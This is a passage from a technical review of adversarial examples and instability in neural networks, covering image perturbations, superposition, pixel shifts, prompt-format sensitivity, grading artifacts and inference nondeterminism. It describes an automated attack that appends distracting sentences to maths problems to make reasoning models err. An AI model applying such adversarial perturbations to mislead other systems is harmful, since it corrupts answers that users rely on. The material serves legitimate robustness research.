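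*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the next-class version rules out this leakage. The robust feature of a dog labelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, so it still strongly indicates the wrong answer. The 43.7 percent accuracy from the next-class version on CIFAR-10 is therefore much better evidence than the 63.3 percent from random targets. Leakage may also have raised the accuracies Mouton and colleagues got on medical images, since they used random targets.

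*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can generalize from a training set of unperturbed images that are all mislabelled, which makes the original result less specific to adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the two cases are similar. If a mediocre classifier labels pictures with green backgrounds "frog", a second network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, which is often right.

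Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also criticized the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Adding a useful, robust feature to a fragile one that predicts nothing gives a sum that meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this, but pointed out that such features could not have produced their results. The perturbations would have changed only the fragile part, so a network trained on them would have failed on the test images.

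### Adversarial examples that are plain bugs

Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by changing the attack. Each step moved the image towards the target class for the attacked network, but towards its correct class for ten other networks trained on the same data. This cancelled most of the changes that all the networks would have responded to.

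Nakkiran then tested whether the perturbations transferred to a newly trained network, and used them to repeat the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the results of training on the relabelled images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct class after relabelled training | Next class after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
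| Modified, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but they rarely transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct classes. The table also weakens Engstrom and colleagues' secondary claim that networks trained on the next-class images learn the non-robust features better than the robust ones. With the ordinary L∞ attack, Nakkiran found the opposite, with 23.7 percent accuracy from the non-robust features and 40.4 percent from the robust ones. The non-robust features still have some predictive value, since 23.7 percent is well above chance, but whether a network learns them better than the robust ones depends on the details of the experiment.

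Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 percent of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by only 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. To fit a wrong label, the network has to give one dark image a different answer from all its neighbours, so its scores must change sharply with small changes in the input. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

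Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that bugs play no part, only that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer as support for their explanation of transfer, because networks had also learned nothing useful from those perturbations.

### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

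In 2026, Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary attack exploits bugs in the network and how often it alters features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. If a perturbation changed this average as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would, it had probably altered features. If the average hardly changed, the perturbation had probably exploited a bug in the attacked network.

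The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. They counted an example as a bug if the average prediction moved by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. The last two columns are for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

| L∞ budget, in brightness levels | Ordinary training: still correct | Ordinary training: bugs among successful attacks | Sharpness-aware: still correct | Sharpness-aware: bugs among successful attacks |
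|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful examples were bugs at the smallest budget, and almost none were at the largest. Gradient attacks seem to use features more than bugs once the budget is large enough to change the features, so this drop does not mean that fewer bugs exist at larger budgets.

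The method assumes that bugs do not transfer, so it can't test whether they do. Crawford and colleagues checked the method another way, by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, but those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 percent of the time and mostly returned to the correct label. Bugs are therefore more fragile than the perturbation on the printed turtle.

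Non-robust features may cause errors even on unmodified inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identified unmodified test images on which attack-resistant networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributed the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features that happen to indicate the wrong class.

### Superposition

Ilyas and colleagues explained adversarial examples by patterns in the data, but another explanation is how networks store those patterns. A layer that outputs 20 numbers can store only 20 features in directions at right angles to one another. It can store more if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because each active feature then interferes little with the others.

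An attacker can activate many features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. A perturbation that activates each by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary images would almost never activate that combination. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but here the overlaps between features determine which directions are dangerous.

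*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis suggested that this packing of features, called superposition, might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

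Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so their evidence there is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on attack-resistant versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which suggests that these versions have less superposition. In the last group of layers, images perturbed with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as unchanged images did.

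Superposition is compatible with the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features, so a second network can learn from them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a more exact test on an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after every perturbation. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched the ones they had calculated from the overlaps between classes. Strong correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98 percent of attacks transferred between them. Without correlations, the arrangements differed and only 5 percent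 transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten classes through a narrow layer. They then compared the overlaps between classes with how attacks changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7 percent of unchanged images correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but that they can also occur without it.

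*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that training against attacks made narrow networks store fewer features but wide ones store more. This is harder to square with the idea that vulnerability comes mainly from superposition, because the training should then have reduced the number of features in wide networks too. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the deeper ones.

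Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations. In a small artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against attacks removed exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and an attack could change the input by a tenth of the average input's length, roughly five times the highest value a weak feature could take. Attacks could easily swamp the weak features, so their removal is unsurprising. Real images may not divide so neatly into strong and weak features.

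### Perturbations shown to people

Perturbations made for networks can also affect human choices, which suggests that non-robust features are not completely invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations computed for a group of networks made people choose wrongly more often than the same perturbations turned upside down, so the extra errors did not come merely from poorer picture quality.

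Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). People saw two differently perturbed versions of a picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. They picked the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness levels.

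This effect is much smaller than a network's confident misreading. Participants had to choose between two options, and the bias appears only in the average over many answers. If a perturbation raised the share of "cat" choices from 50 to 55 percent, it would change about one answer in twenty, without anyone having to believe that the picture showed a cat. GoogLeNet, by contrast, labelled the perturbed panda "gibbon" with almost complete confidence.

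Still, a small effect on people is consistent with *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. For instance, a network may respond to a tiny fragment of fur texture that looks like noise by itself but belongs to a pattern that people also use.

### What would remove the problem

If adversarial examples were only bugs, better ordinary training should remove them, and more data, fewer wrong labels and smoother scores would all help. Training with sharpness-aware minimization, a partial test of this prediction, did reduce the share of bugs. But Crawford and colleagues found that changing the network's features still took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38, the same as after ordinary training, compared with 1.61 for a network trained against attacks. With perturbations limited to five brightness levels, the smoother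 network did no better than the ordinary one.

If useful non-robust features cause adversarial examples, more data of the same kind will not remove them, because the faint patterns predict the labels of new images too. A larger network trained only for accuracy would still benefit from using these features. Training has to discourage them explicitly, which usually lowers accuracy. Mouton and colleagues found that training against attacks reduced accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6 to 76.1 percent, but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded versions from 24.9 to 45.8 percent. A network trained to ignore these features uses less of the information in each image and may need more images to learn from, so extra data could help once the training method has changed.

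If superposition is the cause, scale could help more. A wider network could keep its features further apart, but only if it did not use the extra space to store more of them, and ordinary training does not discourage this. Gorton and Lewis expect a lasting trade-off between robustness and the capacity that superposition provides. The wide networks gained features when trained against attacks, which suggests that the trade-off may ease with size. Some common training methods could make the problem worse. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, their classifier compressed its features into fewer dimensions, and attacks on it followed the overlaps between classes more closely.

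## Small changes without an attacker in photographs and prompts

Most of the perturbations described so far came from a search for errors, and random pixel noise rarely caused any. But a network can also fail when nobody is attacking it. When a camera moves slightly or a user rewords a question, many input values change together in an orderly way, and such changes flip answers fairly often.

### Moving a photograph by one pixel

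In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) made two versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, shifted by one pixel relative to each other, and counted how often a network's top answer changed. In one test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the share of changed answers for five of their six networks. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply ready-trained networks.

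| Network | Cropped photograph | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The researchers chose the shift in advance and applied it to every photograph, rather than searching for one that would fool the network. Resizing the small photographs by a single pixel had a similar effect.

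These networks had seen randomly shifted crops during training, but Azulay and Weiss found that they had learned to ignore shifts only in pictures resembling the training photographs, in which the object is usually large and central. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones, even in the cropping test.

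### Why a shift matters to the network

Most networks discard some values between layers to save computation, for example by keeping only every second one. Because of this step, called subsampling, shifting a picture can change the network's output. Without subsampling, shifting the picture should only shift a convolutional layer's output, since the layer treats every position alike. If the network later adds up that output over all positions, the total should stay the same.

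Suppose a layer outputs 1 where it detects some pattern and 0 elsewhere. The table, a simplified version of an example by Azulay and Weiss, shows a row of six outputs, first with the pattern in the third position and then in the fourth. Blurring replaces each value with twice that value plus its two neighbours.

| Step | Pattern in third position | Pattern in fourth position | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
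| Original output | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Blur the original output instead | 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep every second blurred value | 0 2 0 | 0 1 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Subtract 1 and apply ReLU | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |

Without blurring, the pattern disappears if it falls on a discarded position. Blurring spreads it over several positions, so the total after subsampling is 2 whether the pattern falls on a kept or a discarded position. This works because, by the sampling theorem from signal processing, regular samples preserve a signal only if it has no detail too fine for their spacing. But the next layer can undo this by subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, which makes the two totals 1 and 0 again.

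Blurring helps only partly. In networks modified to blur before subsampling, shifting a small photograph on a black background by one pixel still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time. Azulay and Weiss also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifts never changed its answers, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. But this approach requires far too much computation for large pictures.

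### Rotations and unusual poses

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues both rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. People can see such changes but still recognize the object. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Data | Unchanged pictures | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 changes on a grid |
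|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Only the column for one random change describes a situation without an attacker. On ImageNet, most of the accuracy loss in that column came from rotations, since random shifts alone reduced accuracy only to 73.2 percent. When the researchers added a black border so that nothing was cut off, random changes still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 46.6 percent, so the networks did not fail merely because part of the object had left the picture.

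For most pictures, ten random combinations of rotation and shift were enough to find one that made the CIFAR-10 network fail. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, 2,000 tries with short random perturbations had almost never succeeded. A rotation and a shift take only three numbers to describe, so a few tries cover much of the range, while pixel noise has 3,072 values and mostly cancels out. A gradient search did worse than ten random tries because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained against small pixel perturbations got 58.3 percent of randomly rotated and shifted pictures right, slightly fewer than the ordinary network.

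Objects can also turn in three dimensions. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered digital models of 30 objects that a car might encounter, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3, the network that misclassified the printed turtle, recognized 83 percent of the renderings from common viewpoints. In random poses, the median accuracy per object was only 3.09 percent. These poses included views that a car's camera would rarely capture, such as objects upside down, very close or far away, so this figure is a poor guide to accuracy in traffic. But the researchers also started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. A turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error.

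The wrong answers varied widely, with random poses of the 30 objects producing 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Adding misclassified poses to the training data did not help much with new objects of the same class, so the networks had apparently learned the particular objects they were trained on rather than how a class such as buses looks in general.

### How much of this remains in newer vision models

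Larger models trained on far more pictures are more stable, but not always by much. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulates a slight turn of the camera, which removes a column of pixels from one side of the picture and adds a new one on the other. The table gives the share of photographs whose label changed.

| Model | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Random shift, 9-pixel range | Worst shift, 9-pixel range |
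|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |

DINOv2 flipped less than half as often as the much older ResNet50, but OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion pictures, did no better than ResNet50. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of about 40 percent for a one-pixel shift, but for a different task. In that task, the model picks the most similar picture from 1,300 of the same class, and it fails if any one-pixel shift changes its choice.

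Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. If the picture shifts by a pixel, that crop usually shifts with it, so the network receives the same input and gives the same answer. With one such rule, random one-pixel shifts changed only 0.5 percent of DINOv2's labels, but accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.7 percent. The method works even if the scores are practically random, as long as the same crop always gets the same score.

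Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have similar weaknesses. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but after the picture was shifted by two pixels it answered "no". The researchers then tested several models on eight shifts of up to 16 pixels in either direction. On average, a shift changed 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19 percent of the pictures and Gemini's for 17 percent. If GPT-4o's changes had been spread independently over the pictures, nearly half the pictures would have been affected, so its answers must have changed repeatedly on the same pictures.

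The shifts may not have caused all of the changes in the two commercial models' answers, because such models can give different answers to an identical prompt. The open models provide clearer evidence because the researchers ran them with sampling turned off. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer in 6 percent of cases, and it did so at least once for 17 percent of pictures. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these rates may not apply to the best models of 2026.

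Rewording a question can also change these models' answers. More than 60 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers stayed the same under every change to the picture or under every rewording of the question, but only about half stayed the same under both. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stayed the same were much more likely to be right. In *PARC* (2025), every vision-language model tested was sensitive to rewording, and changes in lighting were among the most harmful changes to the pictures. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) includes a portrait that a model described as a young man when upright but as female after a quarter turn. This single picture with a large rotation illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

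### Colons, capitals and answer order

Prompts contain many details that should not affect the answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the spacing, capital letters and separators in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, for example by writing "PASSAGE:" instead of "Passage:" before a text. They kept the instructions and worked examples the same.

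For each task, they compared the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, a different format reversed the result by at least two points about 14 percent of the time.

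Typing errors and the order of answer options can also change a model's output. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes PromptBench, a benchmark that imitates users' mistakes by altering characters and words, and PRIDE, a method that corrects models' preference for certain option labels. Such a preference can decide close questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 2.0 and its closest rival 1.9, then adds 0.2 to whichever option is labelled A. The model answers correctly if the right answer is labelled A, but if the rival has that label, its score rises to 2.1 and the model chooses it.

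More recent work still finds large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that extra spaces or polite phrases could change a model's predictions. More capable models seem less sensitive to format, but it still affects them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that reached this conclusion and found no format that was always best. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react to changes in phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

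### Sentences about cats

A widely reported example is adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested three additions: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", a reminder to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The question is not really irrelevant, because it suggests a wrong answer.

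An automated search found these sentences, so they are adversarial rather than accidental. For each of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, GPT-4o rewrote an addition until V3 answered wrongly or 20 attempts had failed. The search succeeded on 574 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained to reason step by step. People checked these and found that only 60 percent kept their original meaning. From the successful cases, the researchers chose three additions that do not depend on the problem and tested them on 225 problems.

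The table gives the error rates relative to those on the unchanged problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Error with at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 times | 1.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.83 times |

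So the cat fact did not raise R1's error rate, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* likewise attributes a tripling of errors to phrases like the cat fact. The tripling, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent for R1, comes from counting a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error.

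Three tries also give a model three chances to fail by accident. If R1 makes an error in 1.5 percent of runs, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one failure in three runs is 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4 percent. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2 percent, and the measured rate was 8.0 percent. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would make the accidental rate lower than calculated, so the additions may have had some effect. The separate results for the savings advice and the suggested answer also suggest this. But 1.5 percent of 225 problems is only about three problems, so even a doubled error rate reflects only a few errors.

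The additions also made answers more than twice as long in 16.2 percent of cases for R1 and 9.9 percent for OpenAI's o1.

### Errors made by the grader

Some measured sensitivity comes from the grading rather than the model. Software often grades multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, even if the model would have written something else. For open questions, it may look for an exact phrase and reject a correct paraphrase. The grader can then record an error when a change in the prompt has changed only how the model words a correct answer.

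Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. They compared rigid grading with grading by another language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the right answer. Under rigid grading, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt. With the language model as grader, its accuracy averaged 90.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent between prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

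A rigid grader can work well if it accepts different forms of the same answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, software that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's.

Sclar and colleagues mostly graded by ranking the options' probabilities, so part of their 76-point gap may come from the grading method, though their figures alone can't show how much.

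But better grading did not remove the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 prompts. The table gives the share of questions on which the model was right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
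| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | Both | 73% |

These figures show that prompts matter much less than rigid grading had suggested, and the researchers took them as evidence that prompts have minimal impact on correctness. But on 27 percent of the questions, the model was still right with some wordings and wrong with others. The figures may also understate how much the answers changed, because a model that gives 12 different wrong answers to a question counts as consistent.

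### The same accuracy with different answers

Average accuracy can stay constant while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two versions of a prompt and gets 90 right each time. There are several ways this could happen:

| Relation between the mistakes | Right under both | Right only under the first | Right only under the second | Wrong under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
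| Identical | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| No overlap | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the mistakes do not overlap at all, the model answers 20 percent of the questions correctly under one version and incorrectly under the other. A test that reports only the two accuracies gives 90 percent in every row. To measure consistency, the tester has to compare the answers question by question.

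Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, for example, barely differed between the 12 prompts, yet its result changed on 14 percent of the sampled questions, or seven out of 50. If it had made mistakes on a random 10 percent of questions under each prompt, its result would have changed on about 72 percent of them, so most of its mistakes must have been on the same questions.

The best wording for a prompt differs from question to question, so choosing a single best prompt does not solve the problem. In tests of four models, Sadrieh found that a single wording was rarely the best or the worst on every example. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability in results on individual examples, and for more than 70 percent on some tasks.

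Training on several wordings of each instruction can help, but different wordings can change the same weight in opposite directions. This happened for 57 percent of the weights, and simple averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh reduced this conflict by combining only the changes that matched the majority direction for each weight. When all the model's weights were trainable, this nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

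Repeating the same prompt does not reveal how sensitive a model is to small changes in it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose 20 genes from a fixed table of experimental results. One prompt emphasized statistical significance, and a similar one emphasized the size of the effect. Each could produce a highly stable list over repeated runs, yet for some models the two lists had few genes in common. The change in emphasis may justify part of this difference.

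## A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt

Language models can give different answers even when the prompt is identical. Random sampling explains much of this, but some variation remains at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that even at this setting the results "will not be fully deterministic".

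### One prompt sent a thousand times

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

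All 1,000 completions began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions came from later differences, because the 8 "New York City" completions account for at most 8 versions, leaving at least 72 among the other 992.

The researchers then changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was handling. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical.

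### From a rounding error to a different word

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a small number can vanish when the computer adds it to a large one. The post gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first line of arithmetic, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. Because of this rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The researchers also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

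A server that runs a language model usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch, because this makes better use of the hardware. The batch size affects how the software divides the additions among processor cores. When there are many requests, each core can add all the numbers for one of them, but some cores would be idle if the software did this with only a few requests. It therefore splits each sum between several cores and combines their partial totals.

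Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding them in order rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, so its total is 1,000. If two cores share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and rounds the result to 1,000, while the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. Their sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,012. The two computed totals differ even though no step was random.

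A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, so a different batch size can shift the final scores slightly. At temperature zero, this matters only if the shift changes which token has the highest score. Yuan, Li and colleagues recorded such a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the software chose "have".

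Rounding could erase a lead of almost six percentage points because these runs used BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart. The first run's figures imply a score margin of ln(49.75 / 43.91), which is also 0.125, under the usual conversion into probabilities. So "know" was apparently ahead by a single rounding step in the first run, and the two words were tied in the second.

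The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so one different token affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 prompts from chatbot conversations. They ran each prompt alone and then again on a server receiving six requests a second. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After that, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. Comparing the answers position by position exaggerates the difference, because one extra token shifts all the later ones.

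### A deterministic program whose output varies

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which parallel cores finish plays no part in the usual computation of a language model's scores. It can affect some programs, and people often use it to explain why a model's answers differ. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical bits every time. A server that received the same requests, grouped in the same way, would also return identical answers.

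Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. For the server, the input is the whole batch, and the same batch always gives the same output. A user controls only one prompt in that batch and can't see the rest. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also notes that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch even though a request's result can depend on which batch it joins. Similarly, the display in the cars that stored traffic signs depended on earlier camera frames as well as the current one.

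Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. This reuse can also change the answer, because it changes how many of the prompt's tokens the software processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which reuse could change the answer even when every request ran alone, so that the batch could not vary.

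Image classifiers vary in this way too, though with milder consequences. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) tested classifiers on 75 hardware platforms in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. The platforms produced up to 26 different lists of scores for the same trained network and input. In the paper's terms, the 64 platforms without GPUs were deterministic, because each always gave the same output, but not consistent, because the outputs differed between platforms.

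On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs were not deterministic. Before processing the first picture, the software timed several methods of computing each convolution, once each, and used the fastest. The timings depended on what else the machine was doing, so the choice of method varied too. One GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs on the same input.

These differences rarely changed the label of a natural picture, so an accuracy test would not reveal them. But Schlögl and colleagues note that an attacker can search for an artificial picture that lies between the decision boundaries of two machines and so gets a different label from each. Rounding can also undermine proofs that a network is robust when those proofs assume exact arithmetic.

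### How often the answer changes

For most tokens, the highest-scoring candidate is clearly ahead of the second. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the tokens five models produced in batches of different sizes with those from a fixed reference computation, on mathematics and programming problems. They counted only positions before the two texts had diverged. Batching changed 0.3 to 1.3 percent of these tokens, mostly where the top two scores were close. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring tokens.

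Even a low rate of token changes adds up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing, about 61 percent of 100-token answers would stay the same, but only 0.7 percent of 1,000-token answers would.

The effect of batch size depends heavily on the number format. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed the batch size for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In BF16, the first generated token changed for 2.1 percent of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model showed a difference. The BF16 rates are slightly higher than those of Chu and colleagues, perhaps because many of the inputs were film reviews and text messages without a question, which leave the next word more open than a mathematics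 problem does.

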